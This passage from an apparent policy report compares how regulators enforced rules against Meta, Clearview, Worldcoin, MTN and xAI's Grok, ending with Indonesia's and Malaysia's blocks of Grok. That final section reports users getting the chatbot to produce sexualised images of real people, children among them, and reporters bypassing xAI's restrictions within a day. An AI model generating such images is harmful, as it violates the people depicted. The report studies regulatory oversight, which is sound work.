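Nigerian officials did not back down publicly. The FCCPC called the threat "a calculated move" to turn public opinion against it, and maintained that leaving would not free Meta from its obligations. In ARTICLE 19's *Nigeria's users face a choice of either no rights or no services* (2025), a group of digital rights organisations urged the authorities to stand firm and warned that a shutdown would be an attack on freedom of expression. All three services were still running in August 2025. Techpoint Africa thought a withdrawal unlikely because the Nigerian market is large and Meta had not carried out similar threats elsewhere.

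The NDPC settled about six months after the threat became public. The timing suggests that the threat may have led to the settlement, but no published evidence shows this, and the NDPC gives other reasons for settling.

### Italy's fine against Clearview AI

Italy's experience with Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company, suggests that state weakness does not fully explain either outcome. Clearview gathered pictures of faces from the internet and sold its database to law enforcement. The Italian data protection authority, the Garante, fined it 20 million euros and ordered it to delete the data it had collected in Italy. More than two years later, Clearview had not paid any of the fine or deleted any of the data, Garante commissioner Guido Scorza told a 2025 conference of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The company never answered the Garante's notices. Scorza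 blamed the lack of any international convention that would make an Italian decision enforceable against an American company.

Italy is rich and has an established regulator backed by EU data protection law, yet its case against Clearview failed at the same stage as the FCCPC's. Clearview apparently had no assets in Italy that the Garante could seize and no Italian business that it feared losing. Meta, by contrast, hired senior Nigerian lawyers, appealed and negotiated, as companies do when they want to stay in a market. In this respect, Nigeria had more leverage over Meta than Italy had over Clearview.

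Nigeria still had limited leverage over Meta. In a later private lawsuit, Meta described itself as a Delaware company based in California and denied having advertised an office at the Lagos address that the claimants gave. The mobile operator MTN, which Nigeria fined over SIM registration, would have struggled to make a similar argument because it had masts and a licence in Nigeria. Even a local presence does not guarantee quick payment. Many technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland, but the Irish Independent found in 2024 that the country's data regulator had collected only a small fraction of the fines it had imposed over five years.

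A third Nigerian case shows that weak capacity still matters. The Advertising Regulatory Council of Nigeria had imposed a penalty of 60 billion naira, or about $37.5 million, on Meta's local subsidiary. In June 2026 the Federal High Court in Lagos struck it down because the council had exceeded its statutory powers and denied the company a fair hearing, according to Business Hallmark's *Court voids ARCON's N60bn penalty against Facebook Nigeria*. Meta had raised the same two kinds of objection against the FCCPC and lost, probably because the FCCPC had prepared its case more carefully.

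AI developers could resemble either Meta or Clearview. A company that sells subscriptions to millions of Nigerians will probably send lawyers, because it has a market to protect. But if a developer publishes a model for anyone to download and has no office or customers in the country, it can ignore the regulator as Clearview did.

### The case for settling

Dosekun defends the settlement by saying that the NDPC wants companies to correct their conduct and does not measure success by fines alone. BusinessDay reported that the commission also considers a settlement a faster route to compliance than a long court battle. This argument is reasonable, because users benefit when a company changes what it does with their data, whereas a fine only moves money. The NDPC could also have lost in court, as the advertising council later did, and obtained neither money nor promises. ITWeb Africa's *Meta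 backs NDPC in landmark privacy initiative* goes further and calls the programme a milestone, because an African regulator had made one of the world's largest technology companies invest in protecting local users.

Leaving aside legal costs and delay, a settlement is better than going to court when *S* > *q* × *B*, where *S* is the benefit of the settlement, *B* is the benefit of the full orders, and *q* is the regulator's chance of winning. With an even chance of winning, the NDPC needed a settlement at least half as protective as its orders. The published terms fall well short of that, so any defence of the settlement has to rest on how Meta has behaved since.

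Dosekun says Meta is complying. Ndatse sees no strong evidence that the company treats Nigerians' data differently, and attributes its existing privacy features to a global system shaped by stricter rules elsewhere, such as Europe's. Tracy Keshi, who works on technology and governance at a Nigerian journalism centre, told Premium Times that real change is hard to assess without outside audits or disclosures from the NDPC.

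On 25 September 2026 a Lagos judge held that Meta had profiled Facebook and Instagram users for advertising without a lawful basis, according to *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000* (Rijo, 2026). Meta had argued that its terms of service made the profiling a contractual necessity. It filed its current Nigerian terms and policies with the court in May 2026, six months after the consent judgment. Meta can appeal, but if the judge is right, the settlement had not fixed the practice that the NDPC's consent order targeted.

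The Lagos case is limited evidence that private lawsuits can replace a regulator. A rights organisation represented by Babalola was among the claimants, suing on behalf of Nigerian users, and it won a judgment within nine months of filing. The judge ordered Meta to bring its Nigerian operations into line with the law and to file a sworn statement of compliance by 20 November 2026. But the damages were $100,000, which is 0.05 percent of what the claimants had sought and about 0.3 percent of the NDPC's abandoned fee. The same month, a court in Delta State dismissed a $25 million privacy suit because the claimant had produced too little evidence that Meta had misused her data (Agbo, 2026, *Court dismisses $25 million privacy suit against Meta in Delta*). Individual users lack the powers and the 17 months that the NDPC had to gather such evidence.

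A regulator can settle without giving up as much as the NDPC did. Techpoint Africa noted that Meta settled with the US Federal Trade Commission for $5 billion in 2019 after breaching one of the agency's previous orders. The FTC could demand that sum because it already had an order against Meta. The NDPC set its orders aside, so a future investigator would first have to prove a breach of the general law.

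Keshi warned that the NDPC's retreat could encourage large technology companies to negotiate their way around penalties. The FCCPC is now in talks over a fine almost seven times as large, but it has the advantage of a tribunal judgment in its favour. It could accept less money in exchange for the consent screen and the independent audit, publish the terms, and make the rest of the fine payable if Meta breaks them.

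## Kenya: a small data regulator, the Worldcoin order and the AI Bill

Under Kenya's data protection law, the Office of the Data Protection Commissioner (ODPC), which opened in November 2020, can fine a company at most 5 million Kenyan shillings (KSh), or about $39,000. It could not have imposed fines like the ones Nigeria imposed on Meta. Even so, it took part in a case that ended with a foreign company reportedly deleting the iris scans it had collected from Kenyans. In 2026 a senator proposed a similar office for AI, and the ODPC's record gives some idea of what that office could do.

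### The regulator's means

The ODPC had a budget of KSh 860 million, about $6.7 million, in the year to June 2025, according to the annual report and accounts in the Office of the Auditor-General's *Report of the Auditor-General on Office of the Data Protection Commissioner*. Most of the money came from the Treasury. The auditors noted that two employees with disabilities made up about 2 percent of the workforce, which implies a staff of roughly 100. They oversee every organisation in Kenya that handles personal data. By comparison, Pour Demain recommended at least 160 supervisory staff for the EU's AI Office alone.

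The ODPC received 2,071 complaints that year, about eight per working day, and reported resolving 1,988. It has 90 days to resolve each one. It spent KSh 42 million on investigations and enforcement, or about KSh 20,000 ($157) per complaint, not counting salaries. It spent another KSh 149 million on advertising, printing and awareness campaigns. *Enforcing data privacy in Kenya and Nigeria* (Juma and Faturoti, 2025) points out that many Kenyans, especially in rural areas, don't know their data protection rights, so this may be money well spent for an office that depends on complaints.

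Few complaints end in a formal decision. By the end of May 2025, the ODPC had resolved 7,497 complaints since it opened but had issued only 247 determinations, according to its *GPA Global Privacy and Data Protection Awards 2025 Entry Form* (2025). It had also issued 19 penalty notices and 134 orders to compensate complainants. By January 2026 it had added one penalty notice and 50 compensation orders, going by the totals in allAfrica's *Kenya*. Favouring compensation helps a small office because the prospect of money gives victims a reason to report breaches.

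The ODPC received KSh 754,454 (about $5,800) in fines in 2024/25, less than 0.1 percent of its receipts. This contradicts Juma and Faturoti's claim that penalties contribute significantly to its finances. The annual report lists seven penalty notices for the year in one place and 20 in another, and seven fits the cumulative total better. Even with only seven notices, the receipts average about KSh 108,000 per notice, whereas the ODPC publicised individual fines of about KSh 3 million to 5 million in 2022 and 2023. Either the recent fines were small or companies hadn't paid them.

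Kenyan law caps fines at KSh 5 million or 1 percent of annual turnover, whichever is *lower*, so the cap stops rising once turnover reaches KSh 500 million. A company with a turnover of KSh 50 billion can be fined at most 0.01 percent of it. Nigeria's law caps fines on major data handlers at the higher of a fixed sum and 2 percent of revenue. Italy's fine against Clearview was more than 500 times Kenya's maximum and about three times the ODPC's annual budget.

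A low cap on fines can still hurt a small firm. Juma and Faturoti describe a campaign against digital lenders, which accounted for 54 percent of 555 complaints the ODPC formally admitted. The office audited 40 lenders and fined one of them, Mulla Pride, KSh 2.975 million for repeatedly calling and texting people about loans that others had taken out. This fits Hacker and colleagues' forecast about local deployers.

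The ODPC's plan for 2025 to 2029 would cost KSh 12.6 billion, according to The Standard's *Data protection office launches Sh12.6 billion privacy plan*. That is about KSh 2.5 billion a year, three times its recent budget. Yet the Treasury's contribution fell from KSh 857 million to KSh 810 million in 2024/25, and some of the money arrived late. The ODPC also lists staff retention as a major risk, because companies compete for the same experts.

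### Laws and authorities across Africa

The ODPC is well established by African standards. In January 2024, 36 of the African Union's 55 members had comprehensive data protection laws, according to Juma and Faturoti. *Enforcement of Data Protection Laws in Africa* (Raji, 2026) reports that the number had reached about 44 by December 2025. An undated IAPP article, apparently written between those two counts, found that 39 countries had laws but only 33 had set up or designated a data protection authority.

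A data protection authority can also exist only in law. Lesotho passed its data protection law in 2011 but had still not appointed its commission by March 2026, according to the think tank Cenfri's *Reassessing the role of data protection authorities in Africa* (2026).

Most of the evidence about funding consists of complaints, which are hard to compare:

- In Nigeria, somebody sued the government for failing to fund the data protection authority. Juma and Faturoti add that the NDPC depends on money from other regulators, which could gain influence over it.
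- In Mauritius, the authority said that a budget cut had left it unable to function effectively or hire competent staff.
- In South Africa, the Information Regulator reported funding shortfalls and trouble keeping skilled staff, although it is one of the best-resourced authorities on the continent.

Cenfri blames a "transplant effect", in which governments copied the EU's data protection regulation without the institutions that make it work. It recommends giving more of the work to sector regulators, particularly financial ones, which often have experience supervising how companies handle data.

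### Iris scans for tokens

Worldcoin is a digital identity project that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded. Its parent company, Tools for Humanity, wanted a way to prove that an online user is human. In Kenya, the company scanned people's irises with a device called the Orb and gave them about $40 each in its own cryptocurrency, according to TechMoran's *Kenya Confirms Deletion of Worldcoin Biometric Data*.

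The ODPC ordered the company to stop in May 2023. In August the High Court, on a petition from the ODPC, barred further collection and told the company to preserve the data it had gathered between 19 April and 8 August, according to IAPP's *Kenya orders Worldcoin to cease iris scans, preserve collected data* (2023). Those dates suggest scanning continued for more than two months after the ODPC's order. A parliamentary committee also investigated the project in 2023 and recommended shutting it down, but had no power to order this.

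The Katiba Institute, a Kenyan NGO that litigates on constitutional rights, and four other applicants brought the decisive case, asking the High Court for judicial review. Justice Roselyne Aburili (named by Nairobi Leo) ruled on 5 May 2025. She held that Tools for Humanity had collected sensitive data without proper consent and without the legally required impact assessment, Techpoint Africa reported. She ordered the company to delete the data and directed the ODPC to ensure that it did, according to *Why Worldcoin has deleted data collected from Kenyans* (Kagonye, 2026).

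More than eight months later, in a notice dated 20 January 2026, the ODPC confirmed that the company had deleted all the biometric data it had taken from Kenyans (Capital Business, *ODPC confirms deletion of Kenyans’ Worldcoin biometric data*, 2026). The ODPC said that a comprehensive compliance audit had verified the deletion, TechMoran reported. News reports of the deletion rely on this notice, so the public has no independent confirmation. Deletion is also hard to prove, because an auditor can confirm that data are gone from the systems it inspects but can hardly rule out a copy elsewhere.

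### What the court and the litigants added

The ODPC intervened early and later checked the deletion, and a campaign group could not have made that check without access to the company's systems. But the ODPC's stop order apparently failed, and the deletion came only after a judgment. A company that ignores a High Court order risks contempt of court, which is more serious than a $39,000 fine. Tools for Humanity would have spent that much to scan fewer than 1,000 people at $40 each. Losing everything it had collected in Kenya was a far greater loss to the company than a fine of that size.

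The applicants also made a weak settlement less likely, because a deal between the ODPC and Tools for Humanity would not have ended a case that other people had brought. In Nigeria, the NDPC and Meta were able to end their case by agreement. Ministers also cannot cut the budgets of campaign groups.

Clearview ignored a similar deletion order from Italy's regulator. Worldcoin's business model probably explains part of the difference. Clearview could collect Italian faces from the internet without having any presence in Italy, while Worldcoin needed people to stand in front of a device. A company that has to scan people in person can't work in a country that has banned it, and has a reason to stay on good terms with the authorities if it hopes to return.

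Lawsuits like this one can't replace a regulator for most AI rules. Thousands of Kenyans knew that Worldcoin had scanned their eyes, whereas victims of AI systems often don't know whom to sue. The case also took until 2025 to reach judgment, and the company may have kept the data for more than two and a half years before deleting them.

Litigants have nevertheless started taking broader AI questions to court. According to iAfrica, the High Court issued an order on 6 February 2026 in response to an urgent petition arguing that the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI threatened privacy and equality. A court can find a government's safeguards inadequate, but other bodies have to write the rules and inspect the systems.

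### The Artificial Intelligence Bill

Senator Karen Nyamu's bill, published two weeks after that order, would give the job to an Artificial Intelligence Commissioner. According to the Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest The Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026* (2026), the Public Service Commission would shortlist three candidates, and the president would appoint one with Parliament's approval. The Commissioner could inspect premises, systems and records, demand information, summon witnesses, and issue enforcement notices or fines.

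The proposed office would be legally independent, but its head, the Commissioner, would serve a five-year term and could then seek a second. A Commissioner who wants a second term has a reason not to upset the government. The Data Commissioner serves a single six-year term.

The bill sorts AI systems into four risk classes: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. High-risk systems are those used in critical sectors such as healthcare, education, agriculture, finance and employment. Companies that provide or deploy these systems would have to assess their risks and their effects on human rights before deployment, keep documentation and make decisions traceable. The Commissioner would decide each system's class, which requires some understanding of how the system works.

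Deploying a high-risk system without the required assessment is among the more serious offences, which carry a fine of up to KSh 5 million, two years in prison, or both. Obstructing the Commissioner, which includes giving false information, carries a fine of up to KSh 1 million, six months in prison, or both. A company that skipped its assessment could therefore face a smaller penalty if it hid its records than if it handed them over, provided the office could prove only the obstruction.

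The maximum fine is the same fixed sum as the ODPC's, so even with perfect enforcement it would deter only breaches that save a company less than about $39,000. Prison is a stronger threat, and directors who knew of an offence and failed to exercise due diligence would also be guilty. But the threat applies mainly to people in Kenya, because a foreign developer's directors could avoid prison by staying out of the country.

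The digest lists 16 functions for the new office, one of them twice. It names possible sources of money, including Parliament and donors, but no amount. The ODPC's results for 2024/25 show how much of the comparable work an office with about 100 staff got through:

| Task in the AI Bill | Nearest equivalent at the ODPC, 2024/25 |
|---|---|
| Audit AI systems and monitor them once they are in use | 46 audits and inspections, against a target of 50 |
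| Assess the risks of AI systems and review public bodies' assessments | 76 data protection impact assessments reviewed |
| Keep a public register of high-risk systems, including those of county governments | 6,965 organisations registered, against a target of 10,000 |
| Receive and investigate complaints | 2,071 complaints received; 13 investigations on its own initiative |
| Write guidelines, codes of practice and standards | Eight guidance notes and a data-sharing code |
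| Run AI literacy programmes across the country | Awareness programme in 22 of 47 counties, for lack of money |
| Run sandboxes, where companies test systems under supervision | None yet; the ODPC plans one |

Most of these tasks would be harder when regulating AI. Registering a company that holds personal data is largely paperwork, but auditing a medical model requires judging whether its errors are acceptable. The ODPC missed its audit target partly because some private firms could not afford the accredited auditors. The AI office would have to accredit auditors of its own or do the testing itself.

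### Whether to pass the law first

The argument for passing such a law before the capacity to enforce it exists is that regulators seldom gain capacity without a law. A treasury does not normally fund an office that doesn't legally exist, and specialists can't apply for jobs there. The ODPC's history supports this. Juma and Faturoti report that some organisations once broke the law because the office was short of money and staff and they expected little enforcement, but that it had overcome many of these limits by 2023. It now has a budget line, regional offices and support from donors. The World Bank supported the quality management system that the office launched in 2026, according to the ODPC's *Data Bulletin* (2026).

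Supporters also argue that existing laws leave gaps. The Standard reports that the bill aims to fill them and to align Kenya with its own AI strategy and the EU's AI Act. In the opinion piece *Inside Kenya's Artificial Intelligence Bill and the fight for accountability*, Monyango argues that institutions must remain accountable for hiring, lending and insurance decisions they make using AI.

Progress was slow, however. Kenya passed the Data Protection Act in 2019, appointed a Commissioner in November 2020 and issued its first fine in December 2022. At that pace, the first fine under an AI law passed in 2027 would come in 2030, when the systems the law describes could be long out of date.

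Opponents expect the bill to create a copied institution that would not work, an example of the isomorphic mimicry that Pritchett and colleagues describe. TechCabal reports in *Kenya’s AI bill creates a new digital sheriff with sweeping powers* that the bill borrows heavily from the EU's AI Act, and doubts that Kenya has enough people with the required qualifications. The Commissioner would need a master's degree and at least ten years' experience in a relevant field, plus ten years in management. TechCabal also expects overlap with the ODPC and the telecoms regulator.

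Nyongesa (2026), in *Inside Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill*, warns that the bill could subject a student with a small software project to rules designed for billion-dollar companies. Latif (2026), in *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2027*, a legal analysis from the University of Nairobi, argues that the bill covers AI's effects on individuals but neglects those on the country as a whole.

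The ODPC's record supports a smaller version of the bill. It shows that a Kenyan regulator created by statute can become established and deal with local firms, but not that a new office could take on some 15 functions at once. The bill would partly address this by letting the Commissioner delegate powers to any regulator established by an Act of Parliament. The central bank could then supervise lending models and the ODPC could handle complaints about personal data, much as Cenfri recommends. The new office could concentrate on the few tasks that no existing agency can do.

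Parliament may not pass the AI Bill. The bill had its first reading on 2 April 2026, but in October a Senate committee rejected it over concerns that its penalties and compliance rules would stifle local innovation (Ngugi, 2026, *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board*). By 4 December the committee had recommended that the Senate drop the bill and wait for a national AI policy (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy*). Waiting would avoid creating an office that can't do its job, but a policy alone gives nobody the power to inspect a system or fine its owner. Until Kenya passes a law, complaints about AI will go to the ODPC if they involve personal data, and otherwise to whichever existing regulator or court will hear them.

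## Telecom in Nigeria: the fine against MTN over SIM registration

In October 2015 the Nigerian Communications Commission (NCC), which licenses the country's telephone companies, fined the local arm of the South African mobile operator MTN. By May 2019 MTN had paid 330 billion naira, less than a third of the original fine but worth about $1.7 billion at the official exchange rate when the two sides settled. Neither of the Nigerian agencies that pursued Meta is known to have collected a comparable sum.

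### A breach that the regulator could count

The NCC's *Registration of Telephone Subscribers Regulations* (2011) require operators to register every SIM card to a named person. The operator records the customer's fingerprints, face and personal details and sends them to a central database. An operator that activates an unregistered line, or fails to deactivate one, owes a fine of 200,000 naira per line, about $1,000 in 2015.

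SIM registration was meant to improve security. Tony Ojobo, the NCC's director of public affairs, blamed unregistered and improperly registered SIM cards for some of the country's security problems, according to Engineering News' *Nigerian commission stands by MTN fine, the company's 2nd*. Security agencies can obtain a subscriber's details if a sufficiently senior officer asks in writing and states the purpose.

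NCC staff could find a breach by dialling a number. In 2015 they got through to 402 MTN lines that should have been deactivated, ITWeb Africa reported. MTN owed 200,000 naira for each line and paid the full 80.4 million naira, according to the NCC's *Compliance Monitoring and Enforcement Report* for the third quarter of 2015.

The next fine covered far more lines. When an NCC team visited on 15 September, it found millions of improperly registered lines still active. The NCC received MTN's explanation on 19 October, found it unconvincing and imposed the fine a day later, according to Political Economist's *MTN fine*. The sum was simple:

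5.2 million lines × 200,000 naira = 1.04 trillion naira

The NCC's report for the fourth quarter of 2015 gives the same two figures. The fine was worth about $5.2 billion. Telecompaper's *MTN confirms USD 5.2 bln fine in Nigeria* (2015) reported that MTN counted 5.1 million lines, which would have made the fine 1.02 trillion naira. The company also said it had disconnected the lines in August and September, so the dispute was about timing. But Ojobo said MTN had admitted the breach in a letter of 2 November and asked for leniency.

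Only five weeks passed between the inspection and the fine, whereas Nigeria's competition agency needed 38 months to investigate WhatsApp's privacy terms.

### From 1.04 trillion naira to 330 billion

The original fine was about equal to MTN Nigeria's entire revenue for 2018. It fell in stages:

| Date | Amount in naira | Share of original | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 October 2015 | 1,040 billion | 100% | NCC imposes the fine |
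| 2 December 2015 | 674 billion | 65% | NCC announces a reduction |
| 3 December 2015 | 780 billion | 75% | NCC corrects the reduction |
| 24 February 2016 | 300 billion | 29% | MTN makes an offer |
| 10 June 2016 | 330 billion | 32% | MTN and the government settle |

The NCC did not explain in either of the two December letters how it had set the amount of the fine, according to MTN's *Further update on the fine imposed by the Nigerian Communications Commission (NCC)* (2015). MTN sued, and later hired Eric Holder, a former US Attorney General, to negotiate. Financial Nigeria reported that his offer included government bonds and access to MTN's fibre network, and that the government appears to have rejected it. On the day of the offer, MTN paid 50 billion naira as a sign of good faith and agreed to withdraw its case from the Federal High Court, according to Business Journal.

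According to MTN Group's *Consolidated financial results for the year ended 31 December 2016* (2017), the settlement also committed MTN Nigeria to follow a corporate governance code and to list its shares on the Nigerian stock exchange as soon as commercially and legally possible. It listed them in May 2019. Anyone can check whether a company has listed its shares, but it is harder to check whether Meta has used the "best endeavours" it promised the data protection commission.

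MTN Nigeria's *Consolidated and separate financial statements for the year ended 31 December 2019* (2020) confirm that the company paid the fine in full. It paid 220 billion naira in five instalments between 2016 and 2018 and the other 110 billion in two instalments in 2019. An NCC commissioner confirmed that the last 55 billion arrived on 24 May 2019, according to Nigerian Current's *SIM Infraction*.

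Paying over three years made the settlement cheaper for MTN than paying the full 330 billion naira at once. In June 2016 MTN Group valued the 280 billion it still owed at 212.5 billion, using an interest rate of 14.71 percent. With the 50 billion already paid, the settlement was worth about 262.5 billion naira, or 25 percent of the original fine. The settlement's dollar value is uncertain. IT-Online put the 330 billion at $1.671 billion at the official exchange rate but $902 million at Lagos's parallel-market rate. The naira lost 36 percent of its official dollar value over 2016, while MTN still owed most of the money.

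MTN Group says its negotiations reduced the fine by 34 billion rand. It spent 1.3 billion rand, roughly $90 million, on professional fees for those negotiations, which is about 4% of the reduction.

### Why MTN paid

MTN needed the NCC's cooperation to run its business. A week after the fine, *More trouble for MTN in Nigeria* (McLeod, 2015) cited a Nigerian newspaper report that the NCC had suspended all regulatory services to the company until it paid. MTN Group later listed a "withdrawal of regulatory services" among its difficulties in Nigeria in the first half of 2016. Its Nigerian revenue fell 6.3 percent in the first quarter, although the disconnection of subscribers also contributed. Suspending services costs a regulator almost nothing, and the company's losses grow for as long as the suspension lasts.

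MTN, which had held a Nigerian licence since 2001, also had a lot to lose by leaving. At the end of 2019 its property and equipment in the country had a book value of 625 billion naira, almost twice the settlement, and its annual revenue was 1.17 trillion naira. It had sold its towers to a company in which it kept a 51 percent stake until January 2017, but it still could not have served Nigerian customers from South Africa.

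The breach left little to argue about in court, because the regulations fixed the fine once the two sides agreed roughly how many lines were active. By contrast, a regulator that accuses a company of an inadequate risk assessment has to persuade judges that the accusation is right and that the fine is proportionate.

Political interest also helped, since the security agencies wanted the database and the money went to the federal government. A rule limiting police use of facial recognition would probably have less support in government. Politics also put some pressure on Nigeria to compromise. In the Institute for Security Studies' *Can diplomacy save MTN in Nigeria?*, a representative of the business chamber for Nigeria and South Africa suggested that the fine could damage relations between the two countries.

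A licence alone does not give a regulator enough leverage to enforce its rules. In the same quarter as the MTN fine, the NCC named 26 companies that still owed fees for radio spectrum after a final public warning. Only three others had paid. One of the debtors was Indorama Eleme, a petrochemicals company, which had much less to fear from a telecoms regulator than MTN did. Other debtors may have had no money. The NCC's leverage over a company depended on how much the company earned from rights the NCC could withdraw.

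### Whether registration made callers traceable

Nigeria fined MTN for lines without proper registration, but the security agencies wanted to know who was using each line. Registration doesn't always reveal that, because some dealers sell "pre-registered" SIM cards, which are already registered in someone else's name when the customer buys them.

The NCC fined all four large operators a total of 40 million naira for such cards in the third quarter of 2015. An undated NCC bulletin records another round of fines, totalling 25.2 million naira. At the standard penalty, the two rounds cover only about 326 cards. That count includes only the cards inspectors happened to find, so it is almost no help in estimating how many were in use.

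Later changes to the rules suggest that false identities remained a problem. In 2021 the NCC drafted amendments that would make operators verify a customer's fingerprints and national identity number before activating a line. The draft also added a penalty for pre-registration and limited how many SIM cards a customer could register, which had been unlimited. New regulations followed in 2022, according to *SIM Registration in Nigeria* by Adedipe, a Nigerian lawyer.

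The fine therefore shows that the NCC could enforce registration, but not that the police caught more criminals. Showing that would require data on how often the police traced a caller through the database and whether the name was right. Registration also left ordinary customers with dead lines. Some of them complained to ITWeb Africa, and MTN spent 530 million rand on reconnecting Nigerian subscribers.

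AI rules can fail in the same way. A regulator can easily count the risk assessments companies file, but a company can file a worthless one, just as a dealer can sell a SIM card registered to a stranger.

### What studies of telecom regulators found

The NCC's power over MTN has a drawback for Nigeria, because a company whose fine rises by 106 billion naira overnight, without explanation, may hesitate to invest more. Two years after the settlement, the Attorney General demanded another 242 billion naira and $1.3 billion from MTN Nigeria for alleged unpaid revenue. MTN sued, and in January 2020 the Attorney General withdrew the demand and referred the matter to the tax and customs authorities.

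Levy and Spiller (1994) studied this risk in *The Institutional Foundations of Regulatory Commitment*, which compares telecoms regulation in Argentina, Chile, Jamaica, the Philippines and the United Kingdom. They asked what makes investors trust a government not to seize their profits once the network is built. They found that many kinds of regulatory procedure can work well if something stops officials from acting arbitrarily. Where courts and legislatures are too weak to do this, a government may have to accept rigid rules that leave its regulator little discretion. Five case studies can show how such restraints work, but not how much difference they make on average.

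Wallsten (1999), in *An Empirical Analysis of Competition, Privatization, and Regulation*, tried to measure the difference. He followed 30 African and Latin American countries, including Nigeria, from 1984 to 1997. He compared each country with itself over time, so lasting differences between countries do not distort the result. He also controlled for income, population and several other factors.

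Selling the state telephone company without creating a separate regulator was associated with 1.5 fewer main lines per 100 people, a large drop given an average of about 4.5. With a separate regulator, the drop was only about 0.2. The contrast was sharper for payphones, with 220 fewer per million people without a separate regulator and almost 650 more with one. A separate regulator alone had no clear effect on main lines. Competition helped more consistently. Each mobile operator independent of the old monopoly was associated with roughly 0.2 more lines per 100 people.

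These are correlations, and Wallsten warns that cause and effect may run the other way, because governments may be more likely to privatise a telephone company that is doing badly. His measure of regulation is also crude, because it records only whether a country had a regulator outside a ministry's direct control. He wanted future researchers to collect data on regulators' budgets, staff and enforcement powers. The abstract of the published version, *An Econometric Analysis of Telecom Competition, Privatization, and Regulation* (2001), is more favourable and describes privatisation with an independent regulator as positively correlated with performance.

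*The Effect of Endogenous Regulation on Telecommunications Expansion and Efficiency* (Gutiérrez, 2003) uses a finer measure for 22 Latin American countries from 1980 to 1997. Its index scores each country's telecoms law on the regulator's independence, accountability, clarity of role and openness of procedures. Countries with better scores expanded their networks more and ran them more efficiently, even after controlling for the strong effect of past performance. But an index based on legal texts can give a high score to an agency that does little in practice.

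The evidence is mixed. *Regulation of Latin American's Information Communications Technology (ICT) Sector*, a working paper from a research institute in Barcelona, found signs that weaker regulation encourages investment because companies can charge higher prices. The paper describes its results as suggestive rather than conclusive, and it was supported by a research fellowship from a university chair named after the operator Telefónica.

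All this research measures telephone networks, not whether regulators detected breaches or collected fines. It is most useful as a warning about how regulators use leverage. The NCC got its money from MTN partly by withholding services and bargaining over the total, and investors could see both as arbitrary. A government that wants AI companies to build data centres would do better to publish its penalties, explain any reduction and let a court review them.

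### Which AI companies resemble MTN

A bank or telephone company that uses AI is in much the same position as MTN, because it needs a licence to operate and earns its money locally. An AI developer with a local data centre is easier to act against than one without, but the building gives the state less leverage than MTN's network did. The authorities could close it, much as the NCC sealed the office of Skannet, an internet provider whose licence had expired. However, the developer may only rent space there, and any machines the authorities seized would then belong to someone else. It could also move its computing abroad and keep serving the same users over the internet. A data centre gives the state strong leverage only if it would be expensive to replace or if the law requires certain data to stay in the country.

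A regulator can also reach a foreign product through its local sellers. In 2015 the NCC found that the Nigerian travel site Wakanow was selling foreign SIM cards without a telecoms licence. It told the site to stop selling the cards and deactivate those in use, and Wakanow reported that it had complied. A regulator could give a similar order to a local firm that resells a foreign AI model, but this would not affect users who subscribe directly on the developer's website.

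Only the countable breach carries over from the MTN case to a developer that serves the country entirely from abroad. A regulator can easily prove that such a company missed a reporting deadline or failed to register a system, and the law can set a fixed fine for each day or each system. Collecting the fine is harder, because the developer has no local network to abandon and no licence to lose. A government could require AI services to have a licence, but threatening to withdraw it would work only if the state could order network operators to block a company that operated without one.

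## Blocking an AI service: Grok in Indonesia and Malaysia

Indonesia blocked Grok in January 2026, and Malaysia ordered its network operators to do the same a day later. Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that also works inside his social network, X. Users had been giving it photographs of real people and asking it to undress them. Both governments relied on communications rules older than the chatbot.

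The harm was easy to find. Computer Weekly reported that the research group AI Forensics collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok between 25 December and 1 January, and found people in "minimal attire" in more than half of the images. Some of the victims were children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

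### Three weeks in January

The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC) sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January, demanding technical safeguards. X's replies relied mainly on users to report bad images, according to The Star's *No Grok for now, says MCMC* (2026). The MCMC found this inadequate because the risk came from the tool's design. On 11 January it told internet providers to restrict access to Grok's website and mobile app, according to The Vibes' *Govt implements temporary ban on AI Grok to protect vulnerable groups* (2026). It named section 233 of the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998 among the laws that the images might break.

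Indonesia's Ministry of Communication and Digital acted after less correspondence. Its initial check found that Grok had no adequate settings to stop people making pornography from real photographs, according to VOI's *Komdigi Speaks Out on the Abuse of AI Grok in X*. The ministry suspended Grok on 10 January and summoned X to explain. It acted under Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020, which covers private operators of online services. Literasi Hukum's *Komdigi Temporarily Suspends Access to Grok on X* explains that under this regulation, a platform avoids liability for what its users post only if it moderates content, gives the authorities user information for supervision and law enforcement, and takes down prohibited material.

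xAI had already made one change. On 8 January it limited image tools to paying subscribers, according to Reuters' *Indonesia temporarily blocks access to Grok over sexualized images* (2026). This stopped free users only when they made a request in a public reply to Grok, TechSpot found, and they could still edit images on X's desktop site and in its app. On 14 January X announced two broader measures, which DW quoted. The Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, wherever the user lived. X would also stop users from generating new images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only in places where such images are illegal. The next afternoon, The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still alter pictures through an edit button.

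Malaysia said on 13 January that it would take legal action against both companies, according to LexisNexis' *Grok AI issue* (2026). It sent them further guidance on 16 January, and the communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, met X's representatives on 21 January. Two days later the MCMC lifted the restriction, subject to monitoring. Indonesia announced the return of access on 31 January, after X had promised in writing to improve the service and prevent abuse. A senior official said the promise was a basis for evaluation and that monitoring would continue, according to Marketech APAC's *Indonesia restores conditional access to Grok AI following X Corp commitment* (2026).

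X made its main technical change 9 days before Malaysia restored access and 17 days before Indonesia did. In the meantime, the two governments visibly gained only assurances. The MCMC based its decision on X's explanations and "initial confirmation", according to Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026). Fahmi told Parliament that Grok "can no longer be misused" to make sexually explicit images, apparently relying on what X had told him the day before. X had already claimed once that month to have fixed the problem, and reporters had got round that fix within a day.

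### The slower British and European cases

The UK regulator, Ofcom, contacted X on 5 January, almost as early as the MCMC. The two then took very different routes:

| Authority | First formal step | Action against Grok | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | Block and summons, 10 January | Access cut for three weeks | Written promises from X |
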